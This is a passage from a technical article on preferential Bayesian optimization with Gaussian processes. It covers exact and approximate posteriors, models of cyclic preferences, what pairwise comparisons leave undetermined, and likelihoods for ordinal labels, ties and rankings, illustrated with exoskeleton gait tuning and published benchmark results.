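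We can compute the posterior by drawing many sets of leads from their joint Gaussian distribution restricted to positive values, applying the regression formulas to each set as if the leads were ratings of differences, and averaging the results. Gibbs sampling produces the draws by updating one lead at a time while holding the others fixed, so each update needs only a random number from a one-dimensional Gaussian cut off at zero. The averages approach the exact answer as the number of draws grows.

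A follow-up paper, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), extended the result to data that combine comparisons with ratings. A user could then rate some gaits and compare others, and the posterior would still be exact.

Two other methods also approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, but choose a better one than Laplace does. Expectation propagation replaces each comparison's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors until the means and variances match as well as possible. Variational inference searches for the Gaussian that maximises a lower bound on the evidence. The table shows the results of all the methods for the single comparison above.

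| | Mean utility of A | Variance of each utility | Probability that A wins again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.732 |
| Laplace | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.703 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.735 |
| Variational inference | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.736 |

Even the Laplace approximation is tolerable with this much noise, but it does much worse when the user is very consistent. If √2σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the exact probability that A wins again rises to 0.97. Expectation propagation gives 0.90, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.69, which is lower than its value for the noisier user. With so little noise, the posterior of the difference is nearly half a bell curve, cut off near zero. Its peak is close to the cutoff, at 0.26, but its mean is 1.13.

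Benavoli and colleagues give an example with seven comparisons in which the Laplace approximation fails. Their optimiser also did better with the skew GP than with Laplace. Takeno and colleagues (2023) compared Laplace, expectation propagation and sampling in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*. They found that Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate probabilities for the outcome of a comparison, which can affect an optimiser that uses these probabilities to pick its next question.

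The papers disagree about computing time. Benavoli and colleagues reported shorter run times with their sampler than with the Laplace approximation. Takeno and colleagues cut the sampling time from 1.61 seconds with an earlier sampler to 0.54 seconds with Gibbs sampling, but still found it slow to choose questions this way. These timings depend on the software and the number of draws, so they don't show which method is faster in general. A second of computing is short compared with the 45 seconds that each comparison took in the hip exoskeleton study, but an optimiser may have to evaluate many candidate questions before each trial.

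Much of the field still uses the probit likelihood with an ordinary GP. Wu and Gardner did so in 2026 and left the extension of their question-choosing rule to skew GPs for future work.

### Modelling pairs instead of options

So far, each gait has had a single utility that doesn't depend on which gait it is compared with. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) instead put the GP on pairs of options. They joined the parameters of both options into one vector and trained a GP classifier with a logistic link to predict which option wins. They derived their method assuming that the outcome depends on a difference in utility, but noted that other assumptions are possible. The function a GP learns over pairs doesn't have to be such a difference.

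A model defined over pairs of options has no utility function to maximise, so González and colleagues ranked each option by its average probability of being preferred to another chosen at random from the whole range, which they call the soft Copeland score. This score identifies a best option even when preferences don't fit a single ranking.

The drawback is that the number of inputs doubles. For the Atalante's six gait parameters, the GP would have to learn a function of twelve inputs. González and colleagues named this as a limitation of their method, which they tested only on problems with one or two parameters.

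The model also learns less from each answer. Suppose a user prefers gait A to B and B to C, and the three gaits are so different that their utilities are independent, with variance 1 and σ² = 0.5. If each gait has one utility, the exact probability that the user prefers A to C is 0.78. A GP over pairs with a squared exponential kernel predicts 0.5, because any two of the three pairs differ widely in at least one option and the kernel therefore treats them as unrelated. The model has to learn from data that someone who prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that this takes a lot of data, which makes such models best suited to large datasets.

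A standard kernel doesn't guarantee that swapping the two options reverses the prediction. One remedy is to enter every comparison in both orders, but this doubles the data and only encourages that reversal.

In experiments by González and colleagues, their pair model with its best rule for choosing questions clearly beat a 2010 method by Eric Brochu that gave each option one utility. But the methods also chose their questions differently, and they attributed Brochu's worse results to his greedy choices as well as his model's poor calibration, so the experiments don't show that modelling pairs is better. The benefit of a kernel is clearer. On one two-parameter problem, a method that treated 900 options as unrelated had almost converged after 4,000 comparisons, while the GP found a good solution after 200.

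### Cyclic preferences

A user might prefer gait A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could happen if their criterion changes with the pair, for example if they judge two fast gaits by balance but a fast and a slow one by effort. If each gait has a single utility, only noise can produce such a cycle.

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, built a GP that can represent cycles. It models a function g(x, x′) that is positive when x tends to win, and the kernel ensures that g changes sign when the options swap places. If each option has one utility, then g(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′), and the covariance between g(u, u′) and g(v, v′) follows from the kernel k for utilities:

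k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v)

Using this kernel in a GP classifier gives the same model as Chu and Ghahramani's approach, so an experimenter can use standard classification software without giving up the single utility. Chau and colleagues replaced the sums with products:

k(u, v) k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) k(u′, v)

They proved that, with a suitable k, this kernel can approximate any bounded, continuous preference function that reverses when the options are swapped and fades to zero far away, including functions with cycles. The kernel came from earlier work on other kinds of models. A product is large only when both factors are, so an answer about one pair affects another pair only if each option in one resembles an option in the other. In the example with three unrelated gaits, this model also predicts 0.5 for A against C.

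Chau and colleagues first tested the cyclic model on simulated contests between 30 players. Each player belonged to a hidden group, and each combination of groups had its own utility function. As the number of groups rose from one to five, the accuracy of the one-utility GP fell sharply, while the cyclic model's stayed fairly stable. With a single group, where no cycles exist, the one-utility GP did better than the cyclic model when few of the possible pairs had met. Exoskeleton sessions are usually like this last case, provided the user has consistent preferences.

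They then trained the models on 70% of the results in four real datasets and predicted the rest. The table gives the accuracy of both GPs and of a logistic regression that received every result in both orders.

| Data | Cyclic GP | One-utility GP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between male chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Contests between male flat lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
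| American football games, 2000–2018 | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between computer science papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The cyclic GP beat the one-utility GP on all four datasets, though the difference for lizards was not statistically significant. Chau and colleagues conclude that inconsistent preferences are widespread. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because none of the datasets contains a person's stated preferences. The chameleon data, for example, records the results of fights, not preferences.

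The logistic regression is given every result in both orders, so its weights for the second option are the negatives of those for the first. This makes it equivalent to a model with one linear utility, which cannot represent a cycle. Yet it beat the one-utility GP by 20 percentage points on chameleons and 14 on football, where it was the best model. The GP's near-random accuracy on these two datasets must therefore have causes other than cycles, such as a poorly fitted lengthscale.

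The cyclic GP can also take a lot of computation. In the worst case, when every pair has been compared, it needs a matrix with one row per pair, which is 435 rows instead of 30 for 30 gaits. In a cycle, no option beats all the others, so an optimiser needs a substitute criterion, such as the soft Copeland score, to choose what to recommend.

A model can also explain inconsistent answers while keeping utilities, by giving each option several of them. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) repeated the simulation by Chau and colleagues with such models. A gait could have one utility for comfort and another for stability. A user clearly prefers a gait that is better on both, but two gaits are not really comparable if each is better on one. Someone who has to choose anyway may decide differently from pair to pair, and their answers can then form a cycle.

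Noise alone can also produce cycles. If three gaits have independent utilities with variance 1 and σ² is 0.5, a user who compares all three pairs once will give cyclic answers about 9% of the time. A single cycle in a session is therefore weak evidence against the one-utility model. An experimenter who suspects that changing criteria caused a cycle can repeat the three comparisons, because such a cycle should recur, while one caused by noise will usually disappear.

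## What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons show how a user ranks the gaits. They show how much the user prefers one gait to another only under assumptions about the user's errors, and they never show how good the gaits are as a whole.

### Order, differences and level

A user who never makes a mistake would give the same answers whether their utilities for three gaits were 9, 8 and 2 or 9, 3 and 2. Benavoli and Azzimonti call such utilities ordinal, because any increasing transformation of f represents the same preferences. A GP fitted to error-free answers still produces a smooth curve with definite differences in utility between gaits, but the sizes of those differences come from the prior, because the answers give only the order of the gaits.

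Users make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility between two items is larger, so the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the difference. Suppose a user prefers A to B in 69% of repetitions and B to C in 84%. Under the probit likelihood, the first difference is about 0.5 times √2σ and the second is about 1.0 times √2σ, so the second is twice as large. The model then predicts that the user will prefer A to C 93% of the time, which an experimenter can check.

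This calculation depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. The choice hardly matters for moderate percentages, and the logistic likelihood predicts 92% for A against C. It matters more for lopsided results. Under the probit likelihood, a gait that wins 99.9% of the time has 3.1 times the lead of one that wins 84% of the time, but under the logistic likelihood it has 4.2 times the lead. If a gait wins every time, the answers set only a lower limit on its lead. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore assumes a known bound on the utilities, because the worst-case error would otherwise have no limit. In a pairwise GP, the prior keeps the estimates finite.

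The errors must also be independent. If a user stumbles during one walk and then compares that walk with two others, that stumble can make the gait lose both comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this with 80 comparisons of room temperatures, giving each temperature one fixed error. A model that assumed a new error for every comparison fitted the errors as features of the utility function and underestimated the uncertainty. This risk applies to the exoskeleton sessions run by Tucker and colleagues, who used most walks in two comparisons.

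Even with the right distribution, the answers determine utility differences only relative to the noise scale σ. The likelihood contains f(A) − f(B) divided by √2·σ, so doubling every utility and σ leaves it unchanged. Wu and Gardner conclude that σ is not identifiable and set it to 1, since the scale of f can absorb it. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the prior variance τ² as identifiable, but only after dividing the utilities by σ. The two statements agree, because the answers provide evidence about the ratio τ/σ and the modeller fixes τ or σ by convention. For example, a prior variance of 1 with σ² = 0.5 is the same model as a prior variance of 4 with σ² = 2. A large estimated difference in utility can therefore mean that the user has a strong preference or just that they answer consistently.

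The overall level of the utilities remains unknown under every noise distribution. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether the winning gait is comfortable or merely the least painful. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* sets the level by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, and a pairwise GP sets it through a prior mean of zero. An experimenter who needs a meaningful level could include a familiar reference, such as walking without the device, and express the other utilities relative to it.

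### The comparison graph

Some differences can also stay undetermined, and the comparison graph shows which ones. The graph has one point per option and a line between any two options that the user has compared. Options linked by a chain of lines form a connected group.

If a user has compared only A with B and C with D, the comparison graph has two unconnected groups. Adding 10 to the utilities of A and B but not C and D would leave every answer exactly as likely as before. Without a prior, the answers therefore give no information about whether A is better than D.

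Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive KappaSharp*, worked out how much is missing in general. They started from the matrix Λ, which the Laplace approximation uses to measure how sharply the answers constrain the utilities. Each comparison adds a positive weight to the diagonal entries of its two options and subtracts the same weight from the two entries that link them. The rank of Λ is the number of independent directions in which the answers constrain the utilities. For N options in Ncc connected groups, Shao and colleagues proved that

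rank = N − Ncc

Each group costs one direction, because shifting all its utilities together changes no answer. With four gaits, the formula gives the following results.

| Questions | Groups | Rank | Still undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 2 | 2 | The level of each pair |
| A with B, B with C, C with D | 1 | 3 | The common level |
| All six pairs | 1 | 3 | The common level |
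| A rating of each gait | – | 4 | Nothing |

The rank counts directions but doesn't measure how well the answers determine them. Asking about all six pairs gives more precise differences than asking about three, although the rank is the same. For 30 unrelated gaits and a large, fixed number of equally informative comparisons, repeating only the 29 pairs that link the gaits in a chain gives about ten times the average squared error of spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs.

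Joining separate groups can take many extra comparisons when no prior connects them. Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, collected human judgements of 864 images, each of which redrew one picture in the style of another. People first compared only images made from the same picture and style, which left 72 separate groups. The researchers then collected another 17,040 votes on pairs from different groups to get a single ranking.

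Comparisons across groups were also harder. Agreement on which image was better overall, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means chance agreement), fell from 0.547 within groups to 0.416 across them. If answers across groups are noisier, a model with one noise level σ for all comparisons will misjudge the differences between groups.

### Two new options in every question

The acquisition rule EUBO, a common way of choosing questions, creates many separate groups. Shao and colleagues studied this rule, which chooses the pair whose better option has the highest expected utility. When the parameters are continuous, that pair almost never contains an option the user has already tried. Each question then adds two options and one group, so the rank grows by one.

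In the main experiment, the simulated user first compared six options in all 15 pairs and then answered 50 questions about new pairs. If no option recurs, this gives 106 options in 51 groups. The rank is 55, or 52% of the number of options, and this share approaches one half as the number of questions grows.

Even this is an upper limit, because a noisy answer only partly determines its direction. Shao and colleagues measure this with the effective degrees of freedom, to which each direction contributes nearly 1 if the answers dominate the prior and nearly 0 if the prior dominates. In the earlier example of a single comparison between two unrelated gaits, the total is 0.47 out of a possible 2. Rating both gaits with the same noise would give 1.33.

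Each comparison adds at most one direction, whether it reuses an earlier option or introduces a new pair. If each of the 50 questions had reused an earlier option, the graph would have contained 56 options in one group, and the rank would still have been 55. New pairs spread the same number of directions over more options, so the limit of one half doesn't mean that they waste half of the user's answers.

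The share matters more when options are hard to try. With 30 exoskeleton walks, comparing each gait with the previous one gives 29 answers and a rank of 29, while splitting the same walks into separate pairs gives 15 answers and a rank of 15.

### What the kernel fills in

An optimiser doesn't need the common level, since the best gait is the same at any level. But it needs the differences between groups to judge whether the winner of one pair is better than the winner of another. In a pairwise GP, these differences come from the prior. Shao and colleagues proved that once the differences within the groups are fixed, the levels of the groups follow the prior exactly.

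Comparisons within groups can still inform a GP's estimates of the groups' levels, because the kernel correlates those levels with the differences inside the groups. Wu and Gardner derived a formula for how one more answer changes a GP's estimates. If the user prefers x₁ to x₂, the expected utility of any gait x changes in proportion to the covariance between f(x) and f(x₁) − f(x₂). The expected utility of a gait that resembles the winner more than the loser therefore rises, even if the user has never compared it with either.

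How much this helps depends on how similar the options are. Suppose the user prefers A to B and C to D, each utility has prior variance 1, and σ² is 0.5. B and C are the only two options that may be similar. The table gives the exact probability that the user would prefer A to C, a comparison the user never made.

| Relation between B and C | Correlation | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
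| Same gait | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 lengthscales apart in one parameter | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| One lengthscale apart in one parameter | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| One lengthscale apart in all six parameters | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.50 |

When B and C are very similar, the kernel links the comparisons almost as well as a shared option would. Benavoli and Azzimonti show the same effect with a simulated person's preferences for room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, the model's predictions left it unclear whether the person preferred 20 °C or 18 °C. After 40, the model gave a probability close to 1 that they preferred 20 °C, although the data still did not include that pair.

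Temperature is a single parameter, so any new value is close to one that the person has already judged. With more parameters, the options are usually farther apart. If each lengthscale is half the range of its parameter, two options at the typical (root-mean-square) distance between random points have a correlation of 0.72 with one parameter, 0.14 with six and 0.001 with twenty. With twenty parameters, the kernel therefore hardly links separate groups.

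The simplest remedy is to ask the user to compare the winners of two groups. This raises the rank by one without requiring a new option, but it leaves one fewer question for exploring elsewhere.

### A correction to the fit

Shao and colleagues wanted to improve the estimates without changing the questions. They argue that the fit suffers when the answers tightly constrain some directions while only the prior constrains others. They measure this imbalance by the condition number of K⁻¹ + Λ, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Their method, KappaSharp, adds a penalty to the objective S that the Laplace approximation minimises:

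½ Σᵢ rᵢ f(xᵢ)², where rᵢ = η² / (η + aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, and 1/aᵢ is the prior variance that would remain in option i's utility if we knew the utilities of all the others. An option unlike the others has a small aᵢ and receives a larger penalty. The program searches for the smallest η that reduces the condition number to its 0.9th power, for example from 10,000 to about 4,000.

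The penalty pulls the estimated utilities towards zero but adds no information about the user. Shao and colleagues therefore use it to find the peak of the posterior but leave it out of the covariance formula. Including it there would make the model too confident about the groups' levels, and EUBO would explore less. An adaptive version applies the penalty only if the model has been confident about recent comparisons, which roughly means giving the more likely winner a probability of at least 81%.

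The tests used simulated users on 11 benchmarks, with 50 questions per run and 60 runs per benchmark. The table shows how the utility of the best option found changed relative to the same GP and EUBO without the correction. The last column also omits the correction, but each question reuses an option from the previous one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Adaptive correction | Correction always on | One option reused |
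|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0%* |
| Hartmann | 6 | −0.9% | −4.8%* | −11.8%* |
| Car cabin | 7 | 0.0% | −0.3% | −0.2% |
| Ackley | 8 | −1.4% | −15.6%* | −61.9%* |
| DTLZ2 | 8 | +11.7% | +23.2%* | −93.9%* |
| Levy | 10 | +24.0%* | +18.7%* | −21.7%* |
| Robot pushing | 14 | +5.6% | +1.8% | −24.8%* |
| DTLZ2 | 16 | +15.1%* | +24.5%* | +1.5% |
| Plasma | 16 | +10.9%* | +9.5%* | −11.5%* |
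| DTLZ2 | 20 | +11.9%* | +17.8%* | +6.2% |
| Levy | 20 | +9.7%* | +3.1% | −8.7% |
| Average | | +7.9% | +7.1% | −20.6% |

The largest gain from the adaptive correction is 24.0%, and the average is 7.9%. The "up to 10.9%" in the paper's abstract is the result for the plasma task, tuning a controller for a medical plasma device. Shao and colleagues also varied the comparisons that each run started with. Across all 55 combinations of benchmark and starting data, the adaptive correction did significantly better in 18 and significantly worse in 2.

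The percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks because they depend on the zero point of each benchmark's utility scale. Utilities on the vehicle benchmark are around −5,039, so even a significant loss rounds to 0.0%.

All five significant gains in the adaptive column are on problems with at least ten parameters, where the kernel should link groups least. This fits the explanation that separate groups cause the problem, but a control experiment makes it less certain. The penalty in that experiment affected only the numerical search for the peak, not the peak itself, so the estimates should not have changed. Performance on the ten-parameter Levy function still improved by 18.5%, so some of the measured gains may come from chance or from searches that stopped too early.

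Reusing an option keeps the graph connected, but it gave significantly worse results on seven benchmarks and significantly better results on none. For these optimisers, choosing both options freely helped more than keeping the graph connected. However, the test gave every method the same number of questions, and reusing an option requires fewer trials. When each trial is a walk in an exoskeleton, reusing a gait halves the amount of walking.

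### Inferring comparisons that nobody made

Xia, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation-Augmented Dueling Bayesian Optimization via Preference Propagation*, add comparisons that the user never made. Their method, RADBO, builds on the approach of González and colleagues, which puts the GP on pairs of options. Before each question, it takes these steps:

1. Sort all the options tried so far into three clusters by similarity, and select the cluster whose members are most alike.
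2. Collect the options that have lost to any member of this cluster and those that have beaten any member.
3. Assume that every member beats all of the losers, that all of the winners beat every member, and that all of the winners beat all of the losers.
4. Fit a GP to the real and inferred comparisons together, and use it to choose the first option of the next pair.

RADBO chooses the second option based on its uncertainty under a GP fitted only to the real answers. It discards the inferred comparisons after each round and makes its final recommendation from the real answers alone.

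If the user prefers A to B and C to D, and the selected cluster contains B and C, RADBO infers that A beats C, B beats D and A beats D. With a correlation of 0.92 between B and C, a GP with one utility per option gives these conclusions probabilities of only 0.64, 0.64 and 0.77. RADBO adds all three comparisons to the data as if the user had made them. This can make the model overconfident, because the inferred comparisons just repeat what the real ones already imply.

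Xia and colleagues tested RADBO on 18 synthetic functions and five applied problems, including spacecraft trajectories and car cabin design, with 100 comparisons per run. It usually found better options than the four competing methods. One competitor was the same algorithm without the inferred comparisons, but RADBO's gain over it could come from added consistency between pairs, which a GP with one utility per option already assumes. qEUBO, which extends EUBO to larger sets of options, is a better test because it normally uses such a model. RADBO also beat qEUBO on most problems.

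The inferred comparisons soon outnumbered the real ones on the synthetic function that Xia and colleagues examined most closely. On average, more than half of the inferred comparisons were correct throughout the run, and their accuracy improved over time. Accuracy was lower on a noisy robot-pushing task, where the method also inferred fewer comparisons. The researchers have not yet proved how accurate the inferred comparisons will be or how quickly the method converges.

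Other experiments compared RADBO with optimisers that observe numerical values, giving each method the same total budget. When a value used as much of the budget as a comparison, the best numerical method performed clearly better. RADBO overtook it once a value used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. In exoskeleton experiments, a rating rarely takes more resources to collect than a comparison.

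## Ordinal labels, ties and rankings

Several kinds of answer lie between a numerical rating and a single comparison. A user can pick a label from a short list, say that two gaits feel the same, rank several gaits, or say how strongly they prefer one to another. A GP can learn from any of these with a suitable likelihood.

### Why labels are not numbers

The quickest way to use labels is to code "bad", "neutral" and "good" as 1, 2 and 3 and apply the regression formulas. This assumes that "neutral" is as far from "bad" as it is from "good", which can affect which gait ranks higher. Suppose a user tries two gaits twice each, calling A "bad" once and "good" once, and B "neutral" both times. With the codes 1, 2 and 3, both gaits average 2. With 1, 2 and 5, A averages 3 and B averages 2, while with 1, 4 and 5, A averages 3 and B averages 4. All three codings preserve the order of the labels,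 and the user's answers give no reason to prefer one of them.

Regression also treats "good" as a measurement of exactly 3, so more "good" labels can lower the estimate for an excellent gait. Giving every win a fixed margin has the same flaw.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, avoided both problems by placing cut points on the utility scale. The user experiences gait x as f(x) plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and picks the label whose interval contains the result. A list of r labels needs r − 1 cut points, b₁ to b_{r−1}. With b₀ = −∞ and b_r = ∞, the likelihood is

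P(label j) = Φ( (b_j − f(x)) / σ ) − Φ( (b_{j−1} − f(x)) / σ )

The table gives the probabilities for the four exoskeleton labels if the cut points are −1, 0 and 1.5 and σ² is 0.5.

| Utility of the gait | Very bad | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

For a utility of 0.5, for example, the probability of "neutral" is Φ(1.41) − Φ(−0.71) = 0.92 − 0.24 = 0.68. The intervals can have any width, so the model doesn't assume that the labels are equally spaced. The top interval has no upper end, so another "good" label is never evidence against a high utility.

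The posterior is again not Gaussian. Chu and Ghahramani derived a Laplace approximation and an expectation propagation method for it, and used both to learn the model's parameters from data. An experimenter can also set the cut points in advance. Li and colleagues did this in their exoskeleton study, because learning them during a session can take a lot of computation.

### What a label adds

With only two labels, calling a gait "good" resembles preferring it to an imaginary gait whose utility equals the cut point. In the comparison graph, this imaginary gait would be linked to every labeled gait, so labels connect groups that comparisons leave separate. Suppose the utilities of A and D are independent with variance 1, σ² is 0.5 and the only cut point is at 0. If the user calls A "good" and D "bad", the probability that they would prefer A to D is 0.81, even though they never compared the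 two. If they call both "good", the probability stays at 0.5, and only a comparison can show which is better.

Labels also fix the overall level of the utilities relative to the cut points, which comparisons leave undetermined. Adding 10 to every utility would change nearly every predicted label to "good" unless the cut points also rose by 10. Knowing this relative level is enough to tell whether the winning gait is good or merely the least bad.

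A label chosen from r options carries at most log₂(r) bits. Labels and comparisons reach their limits only if every answer is equally likely beforehand and the user makes no errors. The next table shows how much information one answer carries about the utilities when the gaits are unrelated, each utility has variance 1, σ² is 0.5 and the cut points make all labels equally likely.

| Answer | Upper limit | With noise |
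|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two gaits | 1 bit | 0.41 bits |
| One of two labels | 1 bit | 0.41 bits |
| One of four labels | 2 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Numerical rating | None | 0.79 bits |

With equal noise, a label chosen from four options carries most of the information in a numerical rating. But labels quickly lose their advantage over comparisons if they are noisier. Doubling σ for ratings alone reduces their information to 0.29 bits, and a label with that much noise carries even less. Adding categories doesn't necessarily help, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it makes labelling harder and less reliable.

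### Labels and comparisons together

ROIAL, the method of Li and colleagues, uses both comparisons and ordinal labels. It aims to learn a user's utilities across all acceptable gaits, while most exoskeleton methods look only for the best one. The posterior is proportional to the product of the GP prior, the likelihood of the comparisons and the likelihood of the labels. Both likelihoods use logistic curves instead of Φ because errors with heavier tails worked better in practice. A Laplace approximation gives the posterior means and variances.

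After each walk the user labels the gait and, if they can, compares it with the previous one. ROIAL then chooses the next gait as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of all possible gaits and compute the posterior only for these, which keeps the matrices small.
2. Discard the gaits that are probably "very bad". A gait stays in if its estimated utility plus λ posterior standard deviations exceeds the lowest cut point b₁. A negative λ makes the method more cautious.
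3. Among the remaining gaits, choose the one whose label and comparison should together reveal the most about the utilities.

Step 3 measures information as the model's uncertainty about the user's next answers, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the utilities were known exactly. If the next gait is almost identical to the previous one, the model can't predict the comparison, but the user would be guessing too, so the two terms cancel and the comparison provides no information. The rule therefore favours questions that the user can answer reliably but whose answers the model can't yet predict.

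Li and colleagues simulated users with five labels and three gait parameters. The method predicted answers almost as well when it considered a random subset of five gaits as when it considered every gait, which suggests that many gaits made similarly useful questions. With λ = −0.45, the method visited fewer bad gaits than an unrestricted version. Within the acceptable region, it predicted comparisons about as well as the unrestricted version and labels slightly better.

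The experiment on the Atalante involved three non-disabled users and four parameters: step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Users in earlier work had often suggested changes to the first three. The grid contained 1,750 gaits, and ROIAL considered 500 random ones before each walk. Each user walked with 30 gaits to train the model and 10 more to test it, without knowing when the test began. The test included at least two gaits for each of the predicted labels "bad", "neutral" and "good", and none predicted to be "very bad".

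Most predictions were within one category of the user's label. This is a weak test, because always predicting "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad". According to the estimated utilities, all three users strongly disliked gaits with the lowest pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Roll and duration mattered most to the two experienced users, and pitch mattered most to the newcomer. Because there was only one newcomer, this could easily be a personal difference rather than an effect of experience. Li and colleagues also name noise in the labels as a limitation, since users' experience and the order of the gaits may affect the labels.

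### When the user has no preference

If a user feels no difference between two gaits, the gaits' utilities are probably close, so a "no preference" answer is still informative. Tucker and colleagues discarded such answers in their exoskeleton sessions. Forcing users to choose instead turns these answers into guesses.

Recording a tie as exactly equal utilities would also be a mistake. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a 1956 model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which people state a preference only if the utilities differ by more than a threshold, the just-noticeable difference. Suppose the threshold is 1 and gaits A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6. The user can't tell A from B or B from C, but prefers C to A. Merging tied gaits would put all three in one group and make the preference for C over A look like an error.

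The threshold also supplies a unit for the utilities. Noise-free comparisons alone give only an order, but with the threshold, a stated preference means that two utilities differ by more than the threshold, and a tie means that they differ by at most that much. Benavoli and Azzimonti built a GP on this model and tested it on simulated preferences for room temperature. After 40 answers, the model assigned a high probability to the person being unable to tell 13 °C from 18 °C.

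Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combined a threshold γ with noisy answers. If d = f(A) − f(B), the probabilities are

P(A preferred) = Φ( (d − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(B preferred) = Φ( (−d − γ) / (√2 σ) )

and the rest is the probability of a tie. This is the likelihood for labels again, applied to a difference in utility, with cut points at −γ and γ. With √2σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the user reports a tie 38% of the time when the gaits are equal, 24% when they differ by 1, and 6% when they differ by 2.

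Under this model, a tie can be more informative than a preference. If the utilities of gaits A and B are independent with variance 1, their difference has variance 2 before the user answers. A preference for either reduces that variance to 1.07, and a tie reduces it to 0.70. Discarding the tie would leave it at 2.

Erarslan and colleagues developed their method to tune the extrusion of plant-based meat substitutes. A new sample takes 5 to 10 minutes to make and has to be judged warm, so the operator can compare it only with the previous one. The method picks the next settings so that this comparison should give the most information about the highest achievable utility. It estimates γ from the answers, so it can avoid comparisons that would probably end in a tie or have an obvious winner.

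The method was tested on seven standard functions, with 30 trials per run. The table shows the average difference in utility between the true best option and the final recommendation. In these tests, the EUBO rule also had to reuse the previous option.

| Function | Ties between random pairs | EUBO | New method, γ fixed at 0 | New method, γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
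| Six-hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Learning γ gave the best result every time, and the advantage was statistically significant on all functions except Cross-Tray. However, the simulated users answered according to the same three-outcome model that the method fits, and real people may not.

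On the two functions where Erarslan and colleagues varied the threshold, EUBO was best when users never reported a tie. The new method overtook EUBO once about 10% of random pairs were ties. Over a wide range of thresholds, the new method did better with some ties than with none, because a tie helps rule out large uninteresting regions.

They also argue that ties should influence the choice of questions as well as the fit. As evidence, they report that when they kept the tie model but chose settings with two upper confidence bound rules, the loss on Branin rose from 0.020 to 0.047 and 0.039. But both rules tended to do worse than EUBO, which ignores ties, so they may simply be poor rules for comparisons.

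Three extruder operators then used the method to set temperature, water feed and screw speed. Each made 30 samples and reported two to four ties, close to the rate at which modelling ties began to help in the simulations. All three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found better ones in one to four further attempts of their own. The trial included no competing method, so it shows only that the approach is practical.

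### Rankings

Five gaits can be ranked in 120 ways, so a full ranking carries up to 6.9 bits, while four comparisons carry at most 4. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The user first picks the best of all the gaits, then the best of those left, and so on. For three gaits, with the noise scale set to 1, this gives

P(A, then B, then C) = e^{f(A)} / (e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)} + e^{f(C)}) × e^{f(B)} / (e^{f(B)} + e^{f(C)})

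If the user names only their top k gaits, the product includes only the first k factors. With two gaits, the formula reduces to the logistic likelihood for a comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Nguyen and colleagues (2021) with the GP version.

A simpler approach splits the ranking into comparisons of adjacent items, here A with B and B with C. This works with the usual pairwise GP, but it treats the user's two comparisons involving B as independent. For three equally good gaits, it gives each order a probability of 1/4 instead of the correct 1/6.

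Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) used the simpler approach in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* to compare four kinds of question. In the pairwise kind, the user compared the current winner with one new option. In the other three, the user added the new option to a full ranking, a ranking of only the top few, or clusters of similar quality.

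In 100 simulated runs with five-dimensional options, the pairwise format led to worse options than the other three formats, especially when answers were noisy. Full rankings generally did best. But the simulation counted rounds rather than effort. In each round, simulated users who ranked or clustered judged every earlier option again, with new errors. Zintgraf and colleagues think the extra comparisons can't fully explain the result, because the other formats also reached a higher final utility. But when answers are noisy, repeated judgements could also improve the final choice.

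A study with 50 people on Mechanical Turk limited time instead. Participants looked for the best job offer for a person whose tastes the researchers described, judging offers by salary, probation period and days of working from home. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and all three formats led to jobs of similar quality. So one ranking question was about as useful as 1.5 to 2 pairwise questions and took correspondingly longer. Participants liked ranking best, although slightly more of them found it too much effort.

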